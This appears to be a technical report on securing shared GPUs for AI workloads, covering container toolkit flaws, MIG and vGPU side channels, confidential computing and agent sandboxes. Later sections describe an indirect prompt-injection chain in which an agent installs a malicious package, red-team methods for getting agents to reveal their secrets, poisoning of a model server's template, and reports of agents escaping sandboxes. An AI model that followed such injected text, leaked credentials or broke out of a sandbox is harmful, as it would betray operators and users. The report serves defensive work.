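| September 2024 | 1.16.1 and earlier | Access to the host's files | 1.16.2 |
| February 2025 | 1.17.3 and earlier | Access to the host's files | 1.17.4 |
| July 2025 | Earlier than 1.17.8 | Full administrator rights on the host | 1.17.8 |
| July 2026 | 1.19.0 and earlier | Greater rights and the ability to alter data | 1.19.1 |

INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the September 2024 flaw 8.3 out of 10 in *CVE-2024-0132* (2024). The flaw affected the toolkit's default configuration, but not hosts that used CDI, a newer method of giving containers access to devices. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024) warns that NVIDIA's GPU Operator, which manages GPU software on Kubernetes clusters, also needed an update. Tenable's *CVE-2025-23359* describes almost the same effect for the February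 2025 flaw, and the UAE Cyber Security Council lists the affected versions.

The July 2025 flaw was the most severe of the four, with a severity score of 9.0. *NVIDIAScape*, by Wiz, which discovered the flaw, traces it to a subtle configuration mistake in the toolkit. Tenable's *NVIDIA Container Toolkit < 1.17.8 Multiple Vulnerabilities (July 2025)* lists the affected versions.

A year later, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) rated the newest flaw 8.5. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists no workaround that meets the company's standards, so operators have to install the update.

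In three of the four flaws, an attacker changes something after the software checks it but before the software uses it. This type of flaw has returned twice since the first repair, so an operator should expect more of them.

Each of these flaws could let an attacker bypass MIG through the host's driver, although none is in MIG itself. The attacker first has to run a malicious container, which is easy on a service that lets customers supply their own container images.

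In *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, Ben Sasson and Riancho (2025), who worked with two hosting companies and NVIDIA on the 2024 flaw, advise operators not to rely on containers alone. They recommend adding virtual machines or a hardened container system such as gVisor, which puts another layer between the container and the host's operating-system kernel.

### What a virtual machine separates

A virtual machine behaves like a complete computer with its own operating system. The hypervisor, a program on the host, runs several of them and keeps them apart. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* describes a server that uses passthrough for whole cards and has the NVIDIA driver only in the virtual machine, not on the host.

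Passthrough should block GPUBreach's route to the host, which depended on exploiting the host's driver. The driver would instead run in the attacker's own virtual machine, so taking control of it would give the attacker little. The IOMMU would still have to keep the GPU out of the rest of the host's memory. This is an inference from where the driver runs, and it would need testing.

NVIDIA says its vGPU software gives each virtual machine on a shared card exclusive use of part of the GPU's memory until the administrator removes that machine's virtual GPU. But a manager program on the host creates the virtual GPUs and divides the memory among them, so tenants still share some privileged software even though each virtual machine has its own driver. The MIG flaw of May 2026 affected this manager too.

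| | Containers | Virtual machines with vGPUs | Virtual machines with whole GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system kernel | One for all tenants | One for each | One for each |
| NVIDIA driver | One for all tenants | One for each, plus a common manager on the host | One for each |
| GPU | Shared, with or without MIG | Shared, with or without MIG | Separate |
| Main software that keeps a tenant out of the host | Container toolkit, driver and operating-system kernel | vGPU manager and hypervisor | Hypervisor |

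Virtual GPUs come in two main forms. On most cards the virtual machines take turns on the compute units, while on cards with MIG each can have its own GPU instance. Instances on an A100 still share the bus and last-level TLB, and *MIGraine* found leaks between virtual machines set up this way. NVIDIA's description of the MIG form as running workloads at the same time "without competing for shared resources" therefore goes too far.

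### Leaks between virtual machines that take turns

Jin, Guo and Zhang showed that one virtual machine can learn what another on the same GPU is doing. They presented their paper, *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks*, at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. Their main example was the A10, a GPU without MIG that Microsoft Azure and other clouds divide into virtual GPUs.

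The virtual machines take turns lasting milliseconds and never run at the same time, so an attacker can't observe competition for the bus. Instead, the attacker fills the last-level TLB during its turn and checks on its next turn which of those translations the victim has evicted.

Filling the TLB was difficult because the A10's last level has 2,048 entries, each covering 32 MB of addresses with the 2 MB pages that vGPU software gives to CUDA programs. Filling them all would take 64 GB of memory, but an A10 virtual GPU usually has between 4 and 12 GB. The researchers found that a CUDA program can use memory allocated through Vulkan, a graphics interface, which comes in 64 KB pages. With these smaller pages, each entry covers only 1 MB, so 2 GB is enough.

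vGPU software also made the victim easier to recognize. Operating systems usually place a program's data at different addresses each time it runs, but on a virtual GPU every program kept the same addresses. The same activity therefore left similar traces on each run.

Jin and colleagues used the method to find hidden opponents in the video game Counter-Strike 2 and identify web pages someone was viewing on a virtual desktop, with up to 91% accuracy. Both targets were graphics programs, so the study doesn't show how much an attacker could learn about a language model this way.

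Jin and colleagues didn't test separate MIG instances because these didn't support the graphics functions that virtual desktops need. Their Vulkan method needs those functions too, but the covert channel on Puzl Cloud worked through the same level of the TLB without a virtual desktop. NVIDIA decided that the leak between virtual GPUs was not a bug and lifted its embargo in March 2025. It told the researchers that newer generations would isolate the TLB better.

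### Learning from the length of a turn

An attacker can learn something about a neighbor even from how long it has to wait for the GPU. In *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, Kim, Lim and colleagues used a kernel that runs an empty loop in a single thread, hardly touches memory, and is set to run slightly longer than one turn on the GPU. The scheduler then has to interrupt the kernel, give the neighbor a turn, and let the kernel finish. The kernel's total time includes the neighbor's turn, so by repeating the measurement the attacker obtains a record of how long each of those turns lasted.

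The GPU's own clock counter didn't work for this on some cards, because it stops while another program runs. Kim and colleagues instead used a standard CUDA timing function that any program may call. The method doesn't need access to performance counters. It also doesn't rely on competition for a particular cache, so dividing the caches wouldn't prevent it.

On cards from three NVIDIA generations, researchers could tell which of 20 image models a neighbor was training, with an average F1 score of 94.4%. The score stayed about the same for two sets of training images, so the pattern depended mostly on the model. The researchers also identified which of 200 websites someone was visiting in Chrome about 92% of the time.

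Other workloads running in the background made the attack less reliable. With a fixed number of them, the F1 score for identifying models was about 86%. When the number changed a lot, the score fell as low as 50%, still well above the 5% expected from random guessing among 20 models.

Kim and colleagues tested ordinary time-slicing and MPS, not separate GPU instances. Programs in separate instances run at the same time and don't wait for turns, so this signal shouldn't cross between them. It would probably return if several virtual machines took turns on one instance, as NVIDIA allows on the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition.

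### Protection from the operator

The operator of a host, or an attacker who has taken over its hypervisor, can read an ordinary virtual machine's memory and the data it sends to the GPU. Confidential computing prevents this by encrypting both. It needs a GPU from the Hopper generation or later and an Intel or AMD processor that can encrypt the memory of individual virtual machines.

The tenant must also know that the GPU is genuine, because a dishonest operator could otherwise substitute a device that records everything. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe how the tenant establishes this:

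1. When the GPU starts, it runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.
2. The driver in the virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU agree on a secret encryption key, which the host doesn't learn.
3. The GPU provides signed evidence of its identity, firmware and settings, based on a key that NVIDIA built into the chip. Checking this evidence is called attestation.
4. If the check succeeds, the tenant allows the GPU to start work.

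A company that rents GPUs for a valuable model can store the model encrypted and release the key only after attestation, but this works only if someone makes the check. NVIDIA (2025) explains in its release notes that the GPU accepts no work until software marks it as ready, but a user can also do that by hand. A careless tenant could therefore skip attestation and send its data to an unverified GPU.

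The GPU can't read the virtual machine's encrypted memory directly, so the driver encrypts the data and copies it to a bounce buffer, a region of memory that the host can see. The GPU then copies the data into its protected memory and decrypts it there. Each message includes a tag that reveals any change, and both sides count the messages, so the GPU rejects an old message that an attacker sends again. With newer processors, Blackwell cards can encrypt the connection itself and avoid the extra copy.

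*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) tested two language models on one H100 and found that confidential mode made responses about 21% slower for Mistral-7B and 27% to 30% slower for the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B. Tokens processed per second fell by 17.7% and 21.1%, respectively, so an operator would need roughly a quarter more GPUs to process the same number of tokens.

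Confidential computing also leaves some attacks possible. The operator can still cut off the tenant's power or network, and NVIDIA doesn't claim to protect against sophisticated physical attacks. The host handles the encrypted messages, so it can probably see their timing and size. Encryption also doesn't protect a tenant from a trojan in its own software.

The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition also encrypts the data in its GDDR7 memory. The encryption should make it harder for a Rowhammer attacker to choose what a flipped bit does, but it wouldn't stop the bit from flipping.

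A tenant who uses confidential computing no longer has to trust the operator but has to trust NVIDIA more, and outsiders have difficulty checking NVIDIA's design. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an independent security analysis, found that several of the GPU's security processors appear in NVIDIA's diagrams with almost no explanation of what they do. The researchers had to reconstruct much of the system before they could look for weaknesses, and they reported their findings to NVIDIA.

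### Can several confidential tenants share one GPU?

On its MIG product page, NVIDIA lists up to seven "secure tenants" per GPU on Blackwell systems and promises to isolate each instance with confidential computing on both Hopper and Blackwell. Its deployment documents don't support that promise.

The software has developed more slowly. Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA released a driver for confidential computing on one GPU in February 2024 and one for several GPUs in February 2025. Neither driver worked with MIG, although NVIDIA's white paper listed confidential computing with MIG as an official configuration.

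Later documents still leave out MIG. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential container system list only whole GPUs. That release uses version 26.3.1 of the GPU Operator, so it probably dates from 2026. The configuration template for the RTX PRO 6000 explicitly marks both MIG and vGPU as unsupported.

| Arrangement | Does NVIDIA document support for confidential computing? |
|---|---|
| One virtual machine with one whole GPU | Yes, on the H100, H200, B200 and RTX PRO 6000 |
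| Several virtual machines on one host, each with a whole GPU | Yes, since August 2025 on Hopper cards |
| One virtual machine with all eight GPUs of a Hopper server | Yes, but traffic between the GPUs is unencrypted |
| One virtual machine with several B200s | Yes, with encrypted traffic between the GPUs |
| Several tenants on one GPU through MIG | No, only in advertising |

A user in the forum thread *MIG + Confidential Computing* ran into the same limit, reporting that MIG, which had worked before, could not be enabled on an H100 while confidential computing was active. A reply states that NVIDIA doesn't support the combination, despite what its advertising suggests, but the page doesn't show whether the person replying works for NVIDIA. In another thread, *Multi-Tenant Support in NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) on a Single GPU*, a user noticed that NVIDIA's first white paper included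 several tenants per GPU and that the newer one doesn't.

The H100 may well have the necessary hardware and lack only the software. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* now also includes the Rubin generation and promises protection on "shared or multi-tenant infrastructure". That could describe a server where each tenant has a whole GPU, so it isn't evidence that tenants can share a card.

For now, a tenant has to choose between a small GPU instance and confidential computing. A speech model that needs 10 GB would use less than 6% of a B200's 180 GB of memory, but its owner would have to rent the entire card to protect the model from the operator.

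### Does a whole GPU for each tenant settle the matter?

Giving each tenant a whole GPU removes leaks through the GPU's shared parts, but it doesn't separate the tenants' software. An attacker who escapes from a container to the host can still reach every GPU in the machine.

Fast links between GPUs, such as NVLink, can also leak information. NVIDIA gives ordinary users access to counters that record NVLink traffic. Researchers have used NVLink to learn how other GPUs were communicating, though not to read the data they exchanged. In earlier work, a user on one GPU ran a side-channel attack on another GPU's cache without any special privileges. MIG can't prevent such attacks because it only divides resources within a single GPU.

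Operators can avoid most of this by keeping tenants who don't trust each other off the same NVLink connections, as NVIDIA assumes they will. That is simple if a tenant has one unconnected GPU or all eight in a server. It is harder on the newest machines. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) describes a B300 server in which eight GPUs connect through two shared switches, and the operator can give a confidential tenant one, two, four or all eight GPUs.

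Software on the host sets up these groups before the tenant's virtual machine starts, so the tenant depends on an arrangement it doesn't control, much as a MIG tenant depends on the host's driver. Encryption on the links should keep a wrongly connected neighbor from reading the data, but it wouldn't necessarily hide the amount of traffic.

Tenants also use the same GPU one after another. In confidential mode, the GPU clears its state before the virtual machine closes, and the encryption keys disappear with it. Clearing the state does not undo physical wear. NVIDIA works with cloud providers to prevent a malicious customer from leaving a card unusable for the next customer, but GPUThor showed that a tenant can use up an A6000's spare memory rows.

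For tenants who don't trust each other, the safest way to share a server is therefore to give each one a virtual machine and a whole GPU, with no common NVLink connection. Song and colleagues' slow channel through the host's memory controller would remain. Only separate servers remove it, but they also eliminate all the savings from sharing hardware.

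## Where does this matter for running AI agents?

GPU isolation matters most for agents that can run their own code on a GPU. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as editing a file or running a command, and other software carries them out. Many agents only send prompts to a model server and read the answers. They don't choose which GPU kernels run, so they can't carry out most attacks on shared hardware. If an agent can launch its own kernels, the operator can't assume it is safer than any other tenant just because a trusted employee started it.

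### Agents that only send prompts

A coding agent usually works in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and network addresses it can use. The sandbox doesn't need a GPU. When the agent needs the model, it sends text to a server, and the server's software controls how the GPU processes it.

This rules out GPUThor, for example, which OSG notes works only for someone who can run specially written code on a vulnerable GPU.

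An agent without a GPU can still make other users wait by sending too many long prompts. MIG doesn't prevent this, because all requests to one server run in the same GPU instance. The server has to limit how much each user can send.

Some agents need a GPU. An agent that writes kernels has to run them to see whether they work, and one that repairs a training script may have to train a small model.

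### How a trusted user's agent becomes an untrusted tenant

An attacker doesn't need an account on the machine if an agent there will run the attacker's code. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* identifies indirect prompt injection as the main threat to coding agents. In this attack, someone hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a code repository or a proposed change to a program. On a machine with a GPU, the attack could proceed as follows:

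1. A developer asks an agent to fix a bug.
2. The agent reads a file that contains the attacker's instructions, which tell it to install a certain package.
3. The package runs its own code during installation.
4. That code has all the agent's permissions. If the sandbox has a GPU, the code can allocate GPU memory, launch kernels and time them.

The operator's records still show a trusted developer's account. The attacker may not need the hidden instructions, because the agent might install a malicious package on its own during its normal work.

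NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks systems to find weaknesses, has used malicious packages successfully. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of such tests and calls this kind of misdirection "extremely effective". Some developers have a second language model review each command, but it tends to allow package installs because they are so common in programming. Asking a person to approve every action has a similar problem, because people get used to approving without reading.

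A model file that contains only weights doesn't let its author choose which kernels run on the GPU, although some model formats can also include program code. The Next Web is therefore too broad when it lists downloaded models, along with packages and agents, among the untrusted code that runs on GPUs.

An operator should judge an agent by what it reads and installs. An agent that uses only the company's own code and approved packages is fairly safe to treat like its user, but one that reads public websites and installs whatever it finds there should be treated as an untrusted tenant.

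### One machine with three jobs

Suppose a company has a server with Intel processors and several 80 GB H100 cards. On that machine, the company runs a model server for customers, a coding agent that tests GPU code, and a fine-tuning job, which trains an existing model further on the company's data.

With MIG, all three could share one card. The model server could have a 3g.40gb instance, the fine-tuning job a 2g.20gb and the agent a 1g.10gb. Together they would use six of the seven compute slices and seven of the eight memory slices, leaving room for a second small agent. These proportions fit NVIDIA's advice for the newer GB300, which is to use the smallest instances for development and testing, a quarter of the memory for small training jobs and half for larger inference.

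The table shows what could happen if the agent installed a malicious package. In the last column, each job has a whole GPU with no NVLink connection to the others.

| What the package tries to do | Time-slicing in containers | MIG in containers | MIG in virtual machines | Separate GPUs in virtual machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the other jobs | Easy, because they wait for its turns | Mostly limited to the bus, power and driver | Mostly limited to the bus and power | Limited to the host's processors, memory and bus |
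| Crash them | Can fill the GPU's memory, and NVIDIA promises no fault isolation | Ordinary faults stay in its instance, but a card reset ends all three jobs | The same, but its driver can crash without stopping the others' drivers | Others keep running unless the host fails |
| Learn about them | Which model is running | Which model is running and how long its answers are | Some leaks remain | Very little, through the host's memory |
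| Corrupt their data | Needs a driver or container flaw, or bit flips that nobody has shown on an H100 | The same | Needs a flaw in the hypervisor or virtual GPU manager | Needs a flaw in the hypervisor |

No one has tested this combination of jobs. Researchers measured the slowdowns and most of the leaks on real cards, but with other workloads. The row on corruption is mostly inferred, because it depends on which software the attacker would have to defeat.

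The first two rows matter even without an attacker. Under time-slicing, the fine-tuning job could badly delay the model server's answers. A coding agent also writes faulty GPU code during normal work, so crashes are likely to be much more common than attacks. MIG in containers handles both problems well.

Multi-Instance GPU partitioning is a weaker choice if the agent installs packages from the public internet, because a single flaw in the shared driver or operating-system kernel could expose the customers' prompts and the company's training data. In that case, the company should move the agent to a virtual machine with its own GPU, which could be a smaller, cheaper card because test programs rarely need an H100.

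### How much a covert channel can carry

An agent could leak a secret through a covert channel if the same malicious package was in both its sandbox and the fine-tuning job. If that job had network access, it could then send the secret off the machine.

Sending a large model through even the fastest channels would take months or years. At 8,500 bits per second, the rate researchers reached through the GH200's access counters, 100 GB would take 800 billion bits ÷ 8,500 bits per second = 94 million seconds, or about three years. The table compares this rate with other measured rates and with an ordinary network connection.

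| Route | Bits per second | 256-bit key | 1 MB | 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared TLB, A100 | 31,400 | 0.008 seconds | 4 minutes | 10 months |
| Access counters, GH200 | 8,500 | 0.03 seconds | 16 minutes | 3 years |
| Memory barriers, H100 | 1,570 | 0.16 seconds | 85 minutes | 16 years |
| Host memory, between separate GPUs | 20 | 13 seconds | 4.6 days | 1,270 years |
| Ordinary network connection | 1 billion | Less than a microsecond | 0.008 seconds | 13 minutes |

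These times assume that nothing interrupts the channel and that the attacker doesn't have to repeat any data to correct errors. On a busy machine, the real times would be longer.

The low rates protect model weights and large datasets, but an agent can read a large collection of documents and send only the important parts. A one-page summary of 3,000 characters is about 24,000 bits, which the agent could send in about three seconds at 8,500 bits per second.

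An attacker would use a covert channel only if easier routes were closed. NVIDIA warns in its guidance on agent sandboxes that every network address an operator allows could become a route for stolen data. A single permitted website might let an agent send data in minutes that would take years to send through the GPU.

### Problems that MIG and ECC don't affect

NVIDIA's Red Team found the same four weaknesses in many of the agents it managed to exploit:

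- People who had no business using the agent could give it instructions.
- The agent had tools that could run any code.
- The agent could connect to any network address.
- Passwords and access keys were readable inside the agent's environment.

None of these involves GPU memory. The team's results show that an attacker usually has much simpler options than attacking hardware. They aren't evidence of how common hardware attacks are, because the team mostly tested agents connected to chat systems and doesn't describe any attacks of that kind.

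For example, programmers often store access keys in environment variables, settings that every program in the same environment can read. This is reasonable when only the company's own code runs there, but an attacker can try to steal the keys by asking an agent to print them. Even where network restrictions blocked direct theft, the team could often get secrets through the chat. In one method, the team gave the agent ordinary-looking tasks that led to errors, then gradually persuaded it that the secrets were causing the errors and that it should show them.

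A flaw in NemoClaw, NVIDIA's reference software for running agents, had a similar effect. Tenable's *CVE-2026-24222* (2026) describes how injected text could make an agent read environment variables from the host and send them out. The flaw's severity score was 8.6 out of 10. Running workloads on separate GPU instances would not have prevented the leak.

MIG and ECC also can't prevent harmful tool calls. If an agent has permission to delete files or merge code, an attacker can make it do so with a valid command. NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* recommends having a person approve every action that changes another system and keeping credentials behind a proxy, which uses them for the agent without showing them to it. The red team found that written instructions telling a model to avoid dangerous actions were unreliable, so these limits have to be in software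 that the model can't change.

### Agent sandboxes on a DGX Station

NVIDIA publishes separate guides to MIG and to agent sandboxes for its DGX Station, a machine built around the GB300. The sandbox guide uses OpenShell, an open-source program that restricts what an agent can do.

OpenShell starts a supervisor inside each sandbox, which then starts the agent with limited permissions. NVIDIA describes four kinds of protection:

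| Area | What OpenShell restricts |
|---|---|
| Files | Which locations the agent can read or change |
| Network | Which addresses it can contact, and with which programs |
| Processes | Attempts to gain administrator rights or make dangerous requests to the operating system |
| Credentials | Where the agent can use a key, without giving it the key itself |

#### An agent without a GPU

NVIDIA's *Isolate AI coding agents like Pi with kernel-level policies* describes a setup in which the coding agent, Pi, runs in a container without a GPU and only sends prompts to vLLM, a program that runs the language model on the GPU outside the sandbox. The sandbox's policy allows Pi to contact only vLLM's address and port. The user tests this by asking Pi to fetch a public web page, which should fail.

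This is a good default, but the guide leaves the model server too open. It tells the user to make vLLM accept connections on all of the machine's network interfaces, because the sandbox can't reach it otherwise. Since vLLM doesn't require a key, other computers on the network can also use the model unless a firewall blocks them.

A similar arrangement caused a serious flaw in NemoClaw. According to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026), NemoClaw started a model server called Ollama that accepted outside connections without a password. Researchers showed that a malicious web page could reach the server and add hidden instructions to the template that formats every conversation. ECC can't detect this kind of change, and the agent's later answers followed the instructions even though the attacker had never entered its sandbox.

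NVIDIA released a fix on August 25, 2026. The company lists version 0.0.25 as both affected and fixed, so administrators must check for the specific code change. The OpenShell guide uses vLLM instead of Ollama, and the same attack may not work there. Operators should still block outside access to the server.

A day later, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security told administrators to update both NemoClaw and OpenShell in its *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026). Sandboxes can fail even when the operator has configured them correctly. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026) gives an OpenShell escape flaw a severity of 9.9 out of 10, and The Next Web reports that AI agents broke out of two test environments in the summer of 2026. The DGX Station guide installs OpenShell 0.1.2, which is newer than the versions with the escape flaw.

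#### An agent with a GPU

OpenShell gives a sandbox a GPU only if the user asks for one. NVIDIA's *Manage Sandboxes* shows that the request takes a single option when creating the sandbox. According to NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime enables GPU passthrough for an agent* (2026), adding a GPU doesn't relax any of the sandbox's security rules.

That is probably true of the rules themselves, but none of the four kinds of protection covers what a program does on the GPU. The agent also gains access to the driver, and a container uses the host's driver. The sandboxed agent therefore has more ways to affect the rest of the machine, even though the sandbox's policy hasn't changed.

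OpenShell doesn't divide the GPU either. It leaves access to GPUs and other devices to the underlying platform, such as Docker or Kubernetes, according to NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works*. NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox supports shared GPU infrastructure for multiple developers* (2026) promotes a single GPU server where each developer's agent has its own sandbox with GPU access. Unless the operator sets up MIG or assigns separate cards, those agents may take turns on the same GPU.

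An operator can combine the two guides by first creating MIG instances and then giving each sandbox one. Docker can assign a single instance to a container, but the OpenShell example selects a whole GPU. After starting a sandbox, the operator should run NVIDIA's command-line tool inside it to confirm that only the intended instance is visible.

It's also better to create the agent's instance before anyone needs it. NVIDIA's procedure for changing the layout removes the existing instances on a card, so the model server and the fine-tuning job would have to stop. To restart, they would need the identifiers of their new instances.

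#### Containers or virtual machines

NVIDIA's security advice is stricter than OpenShell's default settings. NVIDIA's Red Team recommends running agents in virtual machines rather than containers. NVIDIA's design for large companies also gives every user a separate virtual machine and runs OpenShell inside it.

OpenShell can create virtual machines itself, but according to NVIDIA's *Sandbox Compute Drivers*, it never selects this option automatically, so an operator who keeps the default settings gets containers. The virtual machine option currently accepts at most one GPU per sandbox and ignores the limits a user sets on processor time and main memory. An agent in a virtual machine could therefore slow other jobs by overloading the host.

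The choice is harder on a DGX Station with only one GPU. In NVIDIA's example, the operator selects the GPU for a virtual machine by its hardware address, which normally identifies a whole card. Giving that card to the agent would leave none for the model server. NVIDIA's vGPU software can assign a MIG instance instead, but it doesn't support this machine's Arm processor. The operator would probably have to choose between running the agent without a GPU and running it in a container with a MIG instance. Running it without a GPU is safer, and many coding tasks don't need one.

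### Which protections to put in place first

Every agent needs limits on its network access and credentials, whether or not it has a GPU. In the red team's tests, when operators restricted the network properly, attackers had to work through the agent itself, which was slower and less reliable. They could still get secrets through the chat, so an operator should also keep long-lived credentials away from the agent.

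For the GPU, the following order makes sense:

1. **Give an agent a GPU only if its task requires one.** No study has measured how many attacks this prevents, but the reasoning is strong because most of the known attacks require code on the GPU. It also costs nothing when the agent only needs to send prompts.
2. **Separate workloads according to how much they can trust each other.** Tests support using MIG against slowdowns, but it's a matter of judgment when the remaining leaks justify a separate card. According to The Next Web, the researchers who developed GPUThor advise against sharing a GPU between tenants who don't trust each other.
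3. **Turn on ECC and the IOMMU, and check that both are working.** Tests on workstation cards support this, since each of the two made it much harder for GPUThor to take over the host. The benefit on HBM cards is unknown.
4. **Watch for sudden increases in memory errors.** The GPUThor researchers suggest treating a sharp rise in corrected errors as an attack in progress. Nobody has measured how many attacks it would catch or how often a worn card would cause a false alarm.

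An operator with many machines can't do all of this at once. OSG advises its sites to start with shared systems, GDDR6 cards and machines where users can run any GPU code. A machine that runs coding agents on a shared workstation card meets all three conditions. The researchers planned to publish GPUThor's code on November 15, 2026, so an attacker may no longer need specialist knowledge to put the attack in a package.

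If the error count rises, the operator should stop the agent's sandbox and save its logs before contacting the user. The user may not know about the package that caused the errors, but the logs may show where it came from.

Deleting old sandboxes also helps, but only partly. The Red Team recommends creating a new sandbox for each task or rebuilding it regularly, for example once a week, which removes malicious programs and forgotten passwords. But preparing the attack on an A6000 with ECC took about four days, so a weekly schedule could leave enough time to finish it. Even a daily schedule might not stop a patient attacker, because a card's weak memory cells stay in the same places and a new sandbox on that card could continue the search.
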